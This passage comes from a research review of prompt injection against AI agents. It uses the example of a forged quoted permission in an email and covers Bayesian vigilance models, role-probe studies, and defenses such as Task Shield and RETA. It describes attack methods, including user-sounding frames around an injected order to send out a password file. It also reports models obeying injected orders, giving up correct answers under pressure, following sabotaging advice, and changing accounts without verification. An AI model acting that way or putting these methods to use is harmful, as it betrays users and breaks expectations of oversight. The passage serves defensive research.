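CLIPS also agreed closely with the average judgment of 100 people who saw the same problems, with correlations of 0.93 for the player's goal and 0.96 for how to help. In the household, it gave the true goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 from words alone and 0.25 from actions alone. (GPT-4V is an old model, so its poor result says little about current ones.)

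Much of the benefit of pragmatic inference comes from doing more than the speaker literally asks for. When a player asked for one red key but needed two to reach the gem, CLIPS fetched both. In another case, someone put three plates on a table and asked for "the forks and knives", and the assistant had to work out that they wanted three of each.

All of this assumes a cooperative speaker. CLIPS models every sentence as part of a plan to reach the speaker's real goal, and the speaker is always the person the assistant serves. If an outsider's sentence got into the input, CLIPS would have to interpret it as part of the user's plan. Good pragmatic inference can therefore make a forged sentence more powerful, because the assistant might also carry out steps that the outsider never mentioned but the inferred plan required.

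### The cost of expecting a teacher

An agent can read too much into someone's choices even when nobody is hostile. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) compare people who simply pursue a goal to people who act to teach a robot what the goal is.

In their example, a robot watches someone walk to a destination and tries to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. Someone who is only trying to get there, and may use the grass, is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement. A teacher who may use the grass always does, to show that it is allowed. If the robot starts out thinking that grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, and then sees the person take the pavement, it should put the chance that grass is allowed at 1 in 3 if the person wasn't teaching, and at zero if they were. A robot that wrongly expects a teacher will therefore be certain that grass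 is forbidden when it has little evidence for this.

The opposite mistake is less serious. Let $H_0$ be a person who isn't teaching and $H_1$ one who is, and let $R_0$ and $R_1$ be the robots that expect each of them. If $U$ is the payoff that person and robot share, then

$$U(H_0,R_1) \le U(H_0,R_0) \le U(H_1,R_0) \le U(H_1,R_1)$$

The proof takes one step for each inequality:

1. $R_0$ is the best response to someone who isn't teaching, so no other robot does better with them.
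2. A teacher chooses behavior that works at least as well with $R_0$ as ordinary behavior does.
3. $R_1$ is the best response to a teacher.

A robot that takes a teacher literally therefore never does worse than one that takes an ordinary person for a teacher.

Milli and Dragan checked this with routes that 60 people had taken through grids of colored tiles, where each color was either safe or lost them points. Some people earned points only for their own route, while others also earned the points of a learner who would see it. As predicted, assuming that a person was teaching worked badly when they weren't. More surprisingly, it worked no better than a literal reading when they were trying to teach. This may be partly because about 30% of the people trying to teach behaved more like the model of someone who wasn't.

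A better model of people may not solve the problem. Milli and Dragan gave the robot a model that predicted the behavior of people trying to teach it much more accurately, but the robot's inferences did not improve. They also construct a case where the model that predicts behavior better is worse at inferring goals. This can happen because the inference depends only on how much more likely an action is under one goal than under another. Similarly, an agent could predict nearly everything Michelle writes and still misjudge how much more likely she is to mention a permission when she has given one than when she hasn't.

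Reading literally does not protect an agent against forgery, though. The quoted reply in Michelle's inbox explicitly permits sending confirmations, so a literal agent that believes she wrote it will send them.

### Understanding without believing

People can understand a sentence without accepting it. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) argues that human communication depends on this ability. Listeners first adopt a tentative "stance of trust" and interpret the words as if they were going to accept them. They then accept what was said only if they find no reason to doubt it. The paper compares this to walking through a crowd, where we trust strangers not to bump into us, but only because everyone is watching where everyone else is going.

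Epistemic vigilance has two targets, the source of a message and its content. Checking the source means judging whether the speaker is competent and benevolent, which can depend on the topic. Joan may be reliable about Japanese prints in general but less so when she is selling one. Checking the content means judging whether the message fits what the listener already believes. If it doesn't, the listener has to give up either some of those beliefs or some trust in the speaker. Sperber and colleagues think that checking the content takes little extra effort, because understanding a message already brings the relevant beliefs to mind.

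Content vigilance helps against orders that have nothing to do with the user's request, but much less against a permission for routine confirmations, because many users might give one.

Source vigilance depends on whom the agent takes the source to be. If the agent thinks Michelle wrote the quoted reply, it will see the source as fully competent to say what she allows and as having no reason to mislead her own assistant. If it treats the correspondent as the source, it has only a stranger's word for what Michelle said. In face-to-face conversation, the listener can usually see who is speaking, but in an email the attacker may supply the only evidence about who wrote a passage. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) notes that anyone can easily describe a source as trustworthy, so a listener learns little from such a description if the speaker may have other aims.

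An early dialogue program, ViewGen, made the rejection of deception an explicit step in finding an implied meaning. Suppose the program reports that it has deleted some files, and Simon answers that David will be happy. The program believes that Simon knows the deletion will upset David. Before it reads the answer as irony, it has to rule out two other explanations:

- *Simon is mistaken.* The program rejects this because it thinks Simon knows that David will not be happy.
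- *Simon is lying.* A liar expects others to believe the lie. But Simon knows the program is aware of his real opinion, so he can't expect to fool it.

Irony remains. The program then looks for a goal that would explain the remark, such as making it realize that it has upset David.

The order of these steps is sensible, but the test for lying works only when the program already has a belief about what Simon thinks. An assistant usually has no such belief about a stranger. According to *Rationality, Cooperation and Conversational Implicature*, ViewGen accepts what someone says only if there is no contrary evidence and the speaker is a reliable source. The forged permission meets both conditions if the assistant thinks Michelle wrote it.

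### Speakers who want something

More recent models let the listener infer the speaker's motives along with the facts. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, start from Rational Speech Acts but give the speaker interests of their own. If the listener takes action $a$, the listener gains $R_L(a)$ and the speaker gains $R_S(a)$. The speaker chooses words to bring about actions with a high value of

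$$\lambda R_L(a) + (1-\lambda) R_S(a)$$

where $\lambda$ is 1 for a speaker who cares only about the listener and 0 for one who cares only about themselves. The listener is uncertain about $\lambda$ and $R_S$, and considers every combination that could explain the words. In their simulations, a listener who was sure that $\lambda = 0$ ignored a recommendation completely.

People seem to reason in roughly this way. Oktar and colleagues asked 77 people to rate a credit card recommended by a stranger, a neighbor, a close friend or a romantic partner. The recommender earned a bonus of up to $1,000 if the person signed up. Participants relied more on recommenders they considered less selfish, and a possible bonus made them more skeptical. When the recommender was a stranger, ratings could fall below neutral, so the recommendation counted against the card. *Rational Vigilance of Motivated Communication*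 (2025) reports two larger preregistered experiments, with 626 and 555 people, whose results also matched a model of this kind.

A speaker can also mislead without lying. For example, a researcher paid by a drug company might truthfully report that some patients improved and leave out that most did not. In *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, Fang, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) simulated listeners who hear such selective truths. Credulous listeners learned quickly from cooperative speakers but were easy to persuade. Vigilant listeners learned more slowly but came closer to the truth, even when the speaker only wanted to persuade them, because they considered what else the speaker could have said.

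*A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) uses the same idea to explain why weak evidence can backfire. If someone who badly wants to convince you offers only a feeble argument, they probably have no better one. This suggests a test for the quoted permission, since a correspondent who had Michelle's permission could often forward her original message with its headers intact. If they are eager for a reply but only type out what she supposedly wrote, the quotation is weaker evidence that she gave permission. It is still some evidence, because honest people also quote from memory when that is easier.

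Paying attention to a claim's source but not to the speaker's motives can be worse than ignoring both. Madhyastha (2026), in *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility*, modeled three kinds of reader and tested them on statements from a fact-checking website. The first considers only the content of a claim. The second also considers who is said to have made or endorsed it. The third considers why the speaker would make the claim. On 427 claims that mentioned such a source, their average errors were 0.45, 0.51 and 0.34, respectively. The second reader did worst because it treated the mention of a source as support for the claim.

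Madhyastha presents this as work in progress, and the program found mentions of sources by counting words like "says" and "claims". The third reader also did slightly worse than the others on claims without such words. But the second reader's mistake closely resembles that of the assistant, which noticed Michelle's name and accepted the quotation as her own words. An assistant that ignored quotations would have kept to its summary, and one that asked why a correspondent was quoting her might have become suspicious.

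### The quoted permission with a possible forger

These ideas can be added to the earlier calculation by giving the email two possible kinds of author. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the author is a forger, who would write such a message with probability 0.8 whatever Michelle wants. With an honest author, the quotation appears with the same probabilities as before, 0.2 if she has authorized confirmations and 0.002 if she has not. Then

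$$P(\text{quote} \mid \text{authorized}) = 0.95 \times 0.2 + 0.05 \times 0.8 = 0.23$$

$$P(\text{quote} \mid \text{not authorized}) = 0.95 \times 0.002 + 0.05 \times 0.8 = 0.0419$$

The prior probability of authorization is still 0.05, so the posterior is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.23}{0.05 \times 0.23 + 0.95 \times 0.0419} \approx 0.22$$

instead of 0.84. In 10,000 threads, about 513 would contain such a quotation. Forgers would have written 400 of those, and Michelle would have authorized confirmations in only 115.

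The quotation is now about 5.5 times as likely with authorization as without it, down from 100 times. No choice of words could have raised this number much further. Let $e$ be the chance that the author is a forger, $f$ the probability that a forger writes this message, $p$ its probability if the author is honest and the user has given authorization, and $q$ its probability if the author is honest and the user has not. The likelihood ratio is

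$$\frac{(1-e)\,p + e f}{(1-e)\,q + e f}$$

It is largest when $q = 0$, meaning that an honest thread never contains such a quotation without authorization. Even then it is only

$$\frac{(1-e)\,p + e f}{e f} = 1 + \frac{(1-e)\,p}{e f}$$

With these figures, the cap is $1 + 0.19/0.04 = 5.75$, and the posterior can't exceed about 0.23 no matter how much the sentence sounds like Michelle, because a forger could have written it too.

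The cap also stops an attacker from gaining by adding quotations. In the first calculation, a second quotation raised the posterior above 0.998. But if a forger is as willing to write two quotations as one, and an honest thread from an authorized user contains both with probability $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$, the cap falls to $1 + 0.038/0.04 = 1.95$ and the posterior to about 0.09. The second quotation makes the agent more suspicious because forgers are more likely than honest people to supply both.

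### A forger the agent does not expect

The weakness is that the agent has to know how forgers write. An agent that has mostly seen forgers plant commands may expect them to write commands, not casual remarks in Michelle's name. The table shows how much depends on this expectation.

| Chance that the author is a forger ($e$) | Chance that a forger writes this message ($f$) | Cap on the likelihood ratio | Posterior for authorization | Posterior for a forger |
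|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 5.75 | 0.22 | 78% |
| 1% | 80% | 25.75 | 0.52 | 40% |
| 5% | 10% | 39 | 0.60 | 31% |
| 5% | 1% | 381 | 0.81 | 4% |

In the last row, the agent still thinks that one author in 20 is a forger, but it expects forgers to use this form only 1% of the time. The posterior for authorization returns to 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold for acting in the earlier example. Reading the forged message makes the agent trust its author slightly more. An attacker who can test messages against the agent will tend to find forms like this because they work.

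An agent could avoid guessing $f$ by always setting it to 1, which assumes that a forger would certainly have written the message the agent is reading. This is too pessimistic, since no forger writes every possible message. But as long as the message is more likely with authorization than without it, a higher $f$ only weakens the evidence, so the agent can't give the quotation too much weight by misjudging how forgers write. The posterior here would be 0.20, barely lower than with $f = 0.8$. The agent would still need a good estimate of $e$, and it would be as suspicious of a typical message from Michelle's colleague as of a clumsy imitation.

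Another approach is to look for limits on what a liar can say. *The Tiglath Pileser principle and models of persuasion* (Conradie, Manoorkar and colleagues, 2026) formalizes a rule that the historian Baruch Halpern uses to read the boasts of Assyrian kings. The kings exaggerated, but their audience knew too much for them to invent campaigns. Halpern therefore asks what the least impressive event behind a boast could be. "I conquered Egypt" might mean a raid on a border post. More generally, a listener who knows which claims a speaker would make in each situation can list the situations that could have produced the claim they heard.

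The rule works less well on a forged permission. An Assyrian king had to respect what his audience knew, but a forger only has to avoid contradicting what the assistant can check. Under the rule, the assistant can infer only that someone typed the quotation. The forger's task would be harder if the assistant had access to Michelle's sent mail.

Conradie and colleagues also warn that a speaker can mislead a listener about how the speaker lies, as a conjurer does by letting the audience think it has spotted the trick. An attacker might let an agent catch one crude forgery so that it trusts a better one. *Under the Influence* (2026), which tests vigilance in language models, cites research finding that human listeners are not vigilant about how speakers exploit their pragmatic inferences.

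### The cost of suspicion

An agent that expects forgers will also ignore honest people. With the figures above, it never acts on a quoted permission, even if there are no forgers and 84% of the quotations reflect a real authorization.

Whether this is a bad trade depends on the stakes. Suppose, as before, that an authorized confirmation is worth 1 and an unauthorized one is worth −4. If there are no forgers, an agent that ignores all quotations in 10,000 threads gives up 100 authorized confirmations and avoids 19 unauthorized ones, for a net loss of about 24. If 5% of authors are forgers and the agent believes every quotation, it loses about 1,477. With these values, being too suspicious is much better than being too trusting. But this could change if missing a message does serious harm, such as when the agent ignores a genuine instruction to cancel a dangerous order.

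Suspicion can also become impossible to correct. After one quoted permission, the agent in the first row of the table thinks there is a 78% chance that the author is a forger. If it carries this figure over to the same person's next quotation, on a different matter, the cap falls to about 1.07. An honest correspondent who made a bad first impression could then quote Michelle accurately for years without changing the agent's mind.

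Asher and Hunter (2022), in *When learning becomes impossible*, analyze a more general form of this problem, "interpretive blindness", in which a learner's beliefs affect how it interprets testimony and its interpretations in turn support those beliefs. They show that under fairly mild assumptions a Bayesian learner can become unable to learn, and that this is especially a danger when it learns only from text or conversation. The agent needs some evidence that does not depend on its opinion of the correspondent, such as an answer that Michelle types herself.

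The agent can also use a different $e$ for different sources. If only one message in 100,000 in Michelle's private chat window comes from a forger, the cap there is about 25,000, and the agent can take her words almost at face value. The same sentence in the body of a stranger's email should change the agent's beliefs very little. To treat the two differently, the agent has to keep track of where each piece of text came from.

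## How well do language models judge who is speaking and why?

The software around a language model uses different *role tags* to mark the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the model's own output and the results of tools. An email arrives inside the tags for tool output, which reliably show that the user did not type it. But the model may not rely on the tags to judge who is speaking. It may also identify the speaker correctly but fail to allow for what that person wants.

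### Text that sounds like the user

An agent may ignore an order in a web page because it recognizes that the order came from the page, or because the order resembles attacks from its training. The agent behaves the same way in both cases, but one that relies on resemblance has little protection against a new kind of attack. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tried to distinguish the two explanations by examining models' internal activity.

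They trained *role probes*, which estimate from this activity which role a piece of text has. Real conversations would be poor training material for a probe, because text in user tags also sounds like a user there, and the probe could learn either feature. So they took 250 passages of ordinary web text for each model and put every passage inside the tags of each role in turn: system (the developer's instructions), user, the model's private reasoning, its answer, and tool output. The words are the same in every version, so the probe can only learn what the tags do to the activity. If $h_t$ is the activity at word $t$, the probe gives

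$$\text{Userness}(t) = P(\text{user} \mid h_t)$$

and similar scores for the other roles, such as "Toolness".

Ye and colleagues then ran the probes on 200 real conversations, once with the correct tags and once with everything inside tool tags. The table gives the average scores for text that users wrote.

| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | Toolness in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
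| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Userness dropped by only 3 to 12 points inside tool tags, when it should have dropped to about zero if these models went by the tags. The models apparently represent "has user tags" and "sounds like a user" in much the same way, and when the two conflict, how the text sounds has more influence.

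A text's position in the input can also override its tags. In gpt-oss-20b, text near the start of the input registers as the developer's even if it has no tags. When Ye and colleagues moved the real system prompt about 100 tokens into the input, the prompt scored only 5% for the system role.

In a diagnostic attack, text that imitated a model's own reasoning succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 10% for the same argument in a different style.

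### Does the confusion cause the attacks to succeed?

To connect the probes to prompt injection, Ye and colleagues hid an order to send out a file of passwords in Wikipedia pages and asked an agent to summarize them. They kept the order the same but wrote 212 frames to surround it. Some frames explicitly said the text came from the user, some attributed it to a tool or the model itself, and some gave no sign of its source.

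One experiment measured the Userness of the order alone in 1,000 trials, before the agent had written anything. The attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest. Only 24% of the frames attributed the order to the user, but every frame in the top 5% by Userness did. So a bare statement about who is speaking, which anyone can type, moves the model's activity in the same direction as the real tag.

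In a regression that holds the declared role fixed, each 10-point rise in Userness multiplies the odds of a successful attack by about 1.8. This suggests that the link between Userness and success isn't only due to frames that name the user being better attacks. But at equal Userness, frames that name the user still have about 2.3 times the odds of success of frames that name the model. Either the frame also works in some way that the probe misses, or the probe measures the model's view of the source imprecisely.

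The experiment shows that the frame affects whether the attack succeeds, because the researchers chose the frames and kept the injected command the same. It does not show that the frame works by raising Userness, since a frame could raise Userness and separately make the agent more obedient. A stronger test would change the agent's internal activity directly, without changing the text, and check whether its behavior changed.

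Because a probe of this kind divides 100% among the roles, its scores also can't show that a passage registers strongly as both the user's words and a tool's output. A model might encode the tag accurately somewhere that the probe does not read.

All 1,000 trials used gpt-oss-20b, a small model, and Ye and colleagues probed no model larger than 120 billion parameters. They conclude that models resist injections by memorizing attacks, not by perceiving roles. This conclusion may be too strong for the best current models. In the study of clarifying questions, Claude Opus 4.7 usually carried out the attacker's goal when the goal was in the user's request, but almost never when it was in tool output. A model that only recognized suspicious goals would have treated the two cases more similarly.

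It is also unclear whether probes could serve as an alarm. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) rebuilt them for versions of Qwen and Gemma and measured how strongly untrusted text registers as the developer's. The AUROCs ranged from 0.63 to 0.82, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and the paper calls this part exploratory.

### Advice from someone with something to gain

Knowing who is speaking is only useful if the agent also considers why they are speaking. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) first tested this on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a simple game. Two players estimate how many more blue circles than yellow ones an image contains. The second player then either gets a number from the first player as advice or secretly sees the first player's real answer. Advice can be misleading, especially if the players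 are competing, so the second player should rely on it less than on an answer seen in secret.

Like people, both models moved their estimates further toward a number they had seen by spying than toward one they had received as advice. But reasoning step by step made the models more trusting overall. When they reasoned this way, they moved more than 60% of the way toward the number in three of four cases, while people moved about a third of the way.

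For a finer test, Wu and colleagues used Oktar and colleagues' rational model of testimony, in which $\lambda$ is the weight a speaker gives to the listener's gain $R_L$ rather than their own gain $R_S$. The speaker chooses the words $u$ with probability

$$P_S(u \mid R_L, R_S, \lambda) \propto \exp\Big(\beta \sum_a \big[\lambda R_L(a) + (1-\lambda) R_S(a)\big]\,\pi_L(a \mid u)\Big)$$

where $\pi_L(a \mid u)$ is the probability that a listener who takes the words at face value will do $a$. The vigilant listener reasons backward from the words to what the option is really worth, averaging over the speaker's possible motives:

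$$P(R_L \mid u) \propto P(R_L) \sum_{R_S,\lambda} P_S(u \mid R_L, R_S, \lambda)\,P(R_S)\,P(\lambda)$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 3 and a product is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1 to the buyer. A speaker can recommend the product or say nothing, and earns a bonus worth 1 if the buyer takes the product. A friend with $\lambda = 0.8$ would recommend a good product 95% of the time and a bad one 14% of the time, so the friend's recommendation raises the probability that the product is good from 50% to 87%. A stranger with $\lambda = 0.2$ would recommend a good product just as often but a bad one 86% of the time, so the stranger's recommendation raises that probability only to 53%. Without the bonus, the stranger's recommendation would raise it to 65%.

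Wu and colleagues gave language models recommendations about finance, real estate and medicine from four kinds of people, each with four possible incentives. In separate conversations, they asked each model how much it trusted the person, how attractive the incentive was, and how good it thought the recommended option was. They put the first two answers into the formula and checked how well the result predicted the third. The table gives the average correlations, along with the correlation between each model's judgments and people's.

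| Model | Agreement with the rational model | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| o3-mini | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| o1 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The large models without built-in reasoning did very well. The reasoning models (o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1) did worse, particularly when advising a user who had received the recommendation. DeepSeek-R1's agreement with the rational model was 0.79 when DeepSeek-R1 received the recommendation itself, but −0.14 when it was advising a user. This is worrying because agents mostly read messages on someone else's behalf.

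Agreement with the rational model measures consistency, since the formula uses the language model's own trust ratings. A language model would also score well if it rated swindlers as trustworthy and believed their recommendations.

### Real advertisements

The agreement almost disappeared on real material. Wu and colleagues took transcripts of 300 paid promotions from YouTube videos, removed brand and product names, and asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B the same three kinds of question. They tested each model in four ways, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and both for itself and for a user. The twelve correlations ranged from −0.01 to 0.19.

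They then added a sentence telling the model to consider why the channel was recommending the product, particularly its intentions and incentives. All twelve correlations rose, eight by a statistically significant amount. The largest gain was GPT-4o's, from −0.01 to 0.31, still far below its 0.91 in the controlled test. Even with the added sentence, results were worse for longer promotions. In one setting, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.39 on the shortest quarter of the transcripts and zero on the longest.

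Distraction by irrelevant detail would explain this drop, and it would matter for agents because the emails and web pages they read are usually longer than a one-line recommendation. But the test itself may account for part of the drop. In the controlled recommendations, the speaker ranged from a stranger to a romantic partner, and the payment from nothing to $1,000. The YouTube promotions are all paid and come from channels the model has no relationship with, so trust and incentives probably vary much less, and correlations tend to be low when the inputs barely vary. Wu and colleagues also point out that the models may have considered how competent the speaker seemed, which the formula leaves out.

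### A puzzle with a bad adviser

In these tests the models only gave opinions. In *Under the Influence*, a study from February 2026, five models had to act on advice while playing Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto goal squares and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The advice comes from another language model that has access to the correct solution. In one condition the adviser tries to help. In the other two it tries to make the player fail, and the player is told either that the advice may or may not be useful, or that the adviser may be trying to mislead it.

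The study's vigilance score counts the trials in which the player followed good advice or resisted bad advice, subtracts those in which it did the opposite, and divides by the total. It excludes trials in which the advice could not have made a difference, such as when a player with a bad adviser fails a puzzle it also fails alone. Scores range from −1 (worst) to 1 (best).

| Player | Puzzles solved alone | Resisting bad advice, no warning | Good and bad advice, no warning | Good and bad advice, with warning |
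|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 98% | −0.52 | −0.42 | −0.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | −0.42 | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58% | −0.40 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28% | −0.36 | −0.07 | −0.06 |

Grok 4 Fast could solve nearly every puzzle alone, so it could check the advice against its own solution. Yet its score of −0.52 means that bad advisers made it fail in 76% of the trials that counted. Even with the warning, it did much worse than alone. GPT-5, which was just as good at the puzzles, failed in only 12%. Evidently, a model that can recognize bad advice will not always check the advice it gets.

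Models that resisted bad advice used more tokens (the pieces of text they generate) than when they played alone, and models that followed it used fewer. This fits the idea that vigilance takes effort, but the models that followed bad advice may have used fewer tokens because they got stuck early and their games were shorter.

The scores probably make some of the players look more vigilant than they were, because Claude Sonnet 4 often gave helpful hints when it was told to mislead. The warning's effect is also hard to judge, because the study never gave the warning to players who had a helpful adviser. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have improved so much because it got better at spotting bad advice, or because it ignored all advice and relied on its own considerable ability.

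### When the user insists

*Correction or Manipulation?* separates these two explanations. Seven models answered exam questions, and a simulated user then told them to change their answers. Sometimes the model was right and the user was wrong, and sometimes the reverse. The user simply disagreed, claimed expertise, repeated the demand or cited a textbook, but never gave an argument.

The study takes its measures from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well someone can tell two things apart from how ready they are to say yes. Let $H$ be the share of cases in which the model gives in when the user is right, and $F$ the share in which it gives in when the user is wrong. Then

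$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[z(H) + z(F)\big]$$

where $z$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. A higher $d'$ means better discrimination, and a negative $c$ means that the model gives in easily. For example, a model that yields to 90% of correct users and 50% of mistaken ones has a $d'$ of 1.28 and a $c$ of −0.64. One that yields to 50% and 10% has the same $d'$ and a $c$ of +0.64. The second model looks more vigilant if we count only the mistakes it lets through, but it is just more stubborn.

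In a second experiment, the same models worked as customer-support agents. They could change the email address on an account only if a system message confirmed that the user had passed a verification check. Users pressured them in similar ways.

| Model | Gave up a correct answer | $d'$ | Changed an account without verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna and Luna Pro | at most 25% | 1.5 to 1.8 | 0 of 960 conversations each |
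| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55% to 97% | below 0.9 | 0 of 960 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% to 100% | not measurable | 0 of 960 |
| Ministral 3 14B | between 53% and 81% | below 0.9 | 0 of 960 |
| Ministral 3 8B | between 53% and 81% | below 0.9 | 12 of 960 |
| Ministral 3 3B | between 53% and 81% | below 0.9 | 58 of 672 |

Stronger wording made little difference to most models, though it made the two GPT-6 models less likely to give in. Citations had more effect. They made five of the seven models more likely to concede than plain disagreement did, and four of them worse at telling whether the user was right. The cited textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, so a model that recognized the real ones should have done better.

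Llama gave up almost every correct answer but never changed an account without verification. The support agents had a clear rule, and the fact it depended on came from a system message that the user could not write. So the result shows that most of these models can follow a rule about sources when the source is plainly marked, but not that they can work out whom to believe. The smallest model, Ministral 3B, had trouble even with the rule. Of its 58 violations, 45 came after the user claimed some authority, a tactic that worked in 36% of the conversations where it was used.

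The researchers also tried telling the model to change an answer only for reasons that still hold up when re-examined. When users claimed expertise, this reduced Llama's concessions to mistaken users from 97% to 11%, but also those to correct users from 99% to 38%. GPT-6 Luna conceded less often to correct and mistaken users alike, and its $d'$ did not improve. The instruction mostly made these two models less likely to concede, regardless of whether the user was right, and it barely changed how often Ministral 3B conceded.

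### Misunderstanding without deception

An agent can also go wrong when every speaker is honest. In *Flout at Your Own Risk* (VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2026), three language models each saw a different side of a block structure and told a fourth, the builder, how to copy it. They all had the same goal, an accurate copy. In games where GPT-4.1-mini played every part, the share of correctly placed blocks rose by only 1.4 percentage points over 20 turns.

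Prompting the builder to think about what the speakers meant did not help by itself. A tool that let the builder work out the likely effect of each instruction before acting raised the gain to 5.8 points, and using the tool and the prompt together raised it to 8.7. Some of what looks like poor vigilance in the Sokoban study may therefore be ordinary trouble using advice. But nearly every player in that study did well with a helpful adviser, so trouble using advice can't be the main explanation.

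### Source, motive or action?

The evidence that models misidentify sources is the most relevant to prompt injection because it comes from actual injections. The results from the adaptive emails also fit it. A model whose only weakness was judging motives badly should have given in to arguments as readily as to forged permission, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave in to arguments less readily. GPT-5.2 gave in to arguments fairly often, so the balance between the two weaknesses probably differs between models.

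Models can weigh motives when someone spells them out in a few lines. They do it much less reliably when the motive is buried in a long text or when they are acting for someone else, though the evidence for this comes from models from 2024 and early 2025. This ability also doesn't help an agent that already thinks Michelle wrote the sentence.

The studies differ most on whether a correct judgment leads to a correct action. In the Sokoban study, Grok 4 Fast followed advice that ruined puzzles it could solve. Llama 3.3 70B, tested as a support agent, acted correctly even when it gave wrong answers under pressure. This may be because the support agents had an explicit rule, while the Sokoban players had to judge for themselves how good the advice was. But the Sokoban study doesn't report whether Grok judged the advice to be good, so Grok may have misjudged it or followed it despite judging it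 correctly.

The results from the role probes and *The Agent Knew* can both be true, despite a similar tension between them. *The Agent Knew* found that a model's activity contained enough information to identify actions that came from an injection. A model may represent a planted order as the user's when it reads the order, and its later activity may still indicate that the resulting action does not belong to the task.

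The two papers also report different effects of prompting, but they use different measures. Wu and colleagues' extra sentence helped, but they measured whether a model's opinions fit its own view of the speaker. A reminder about motives could improve that fit without making the model any better at telling honest speakers from dishonest ones. Only the $d'$ measure in *Correction or Manipulation?* tests that ability directly. The instruction in that paper mostly changed how readily models gave in, and it improved $d'$ only for Llama, which had been conceding to almost everyone.

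In Michelle's case the error was about the source, but better attention to role tags would only partly fix it, because the tags mark the whole email as tool output and don't show who wrote the reply quoted inside it.

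## Which defenses tie an agent to the user's request, and what do they cost?

Role tags can't establish who wrote a quoted reply, so developers can compare the agent's actions with the user's request. An outsider normally can't change that request, because the user typed it before the agent read anything else.

Defenses that tie an agent to the user's request differ in how far they let outside material change the agent's belief about what its user wants. They range from letting the agent read everything and having a checker review its actions afterward to making the agent decide what it will do before it reads any outside material.

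### Checking each action against the request

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, describe a checker that works in four steps:

1. A language model extracts the instructions from every message, including implied ones. Those in the user's own messages form a list of the user's tasks.
2. The model scores every other instruction, and every tool call the agent proposes, from 0 to 1 on how much it contributes to each task on the list.
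3. If an instruction's scores add up to zero, Task Shield treats it as misaligned.
4. Task Shield blocks misaligned tool calls and reminds the agent of the user's tasks.

Indirect steps can score high, such as looking up free rooms when the user wants a meeting room, even though the lookup doesn't book one.

Sending a confirmation contributes nothing to a summary, so Task Shield should stop the reply in Michelle's name. The forged permission can't get onto the task list either. But the scoring model uses outside text as context, so an attacker could try to make the confirmation look like part of the job, and any score above zero would let the reply through.

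On AgentDojo, Task Shield reduced the success rate of the strongest fixed attack on GPT-4o from 47.7% to 2.1%. GPT-4o also completed slightly more ordinary tasks with Task Shield (73.2%) than without it (69.1%). Jia and colleagues tested only fixed attacks and acknowledge that adaptive attacks could exploit the scoring model.

*AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) hides the raw outside text from the checker. The checker receives only the developer's instructions, the user's request, and a record of earlier tool calls with short summaries of their results. It checks whether this assistant should use the tool at all, whether the action serves the request, and whether details such as the recipient match what the user or the earlier steps established. If a check fails, the agent gets an explanation and one more try, which is not checked. Attacks succeeded 0.65% of the time and usefulness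 fell by only 1.45% on average, but all the attacks were hand-written. Because the checker can't read the refund claim, it can't judge whether the department head approved it.

A developer can instead train the agent to make the comparison itself. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, call their method RETA. A simulated attacker first writes injections and earns a reward for successful ones, with a bonus for strategies it has not used before. The agent then trains on these injections. Each time a tool returns something, it has to reason about whether its next action follows from the user's task, and it earns a reward for rejecting the planted task and finishing the real one. Six kinds of adaptive attack each succeeded less than 10% of the time, with averages of 2.9% and 3.8% on the two models tested.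 (The paper describes Task Shield as a prompt with no separate check, which doesn't match Jia and colleagues' own description.)

The bonus for new strategies matters because an attacker that wins often may be repeating one trick. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, shows this with two attack generators. The first beat the untrained agent 68.8% of the time and the second only 33.4%. But the agent trained on the first generator's attacks was easier to fool afterward. The strongest of three unfamiliar attacks succeeded against it 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for the agent trained on the second's. PIPETTE also rewards variety, and adaptive attacks on its agents succeeded between 0% and 10% of the time on AgentDojo, while the agents lost little usefulness.

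### Tracing an action to its source

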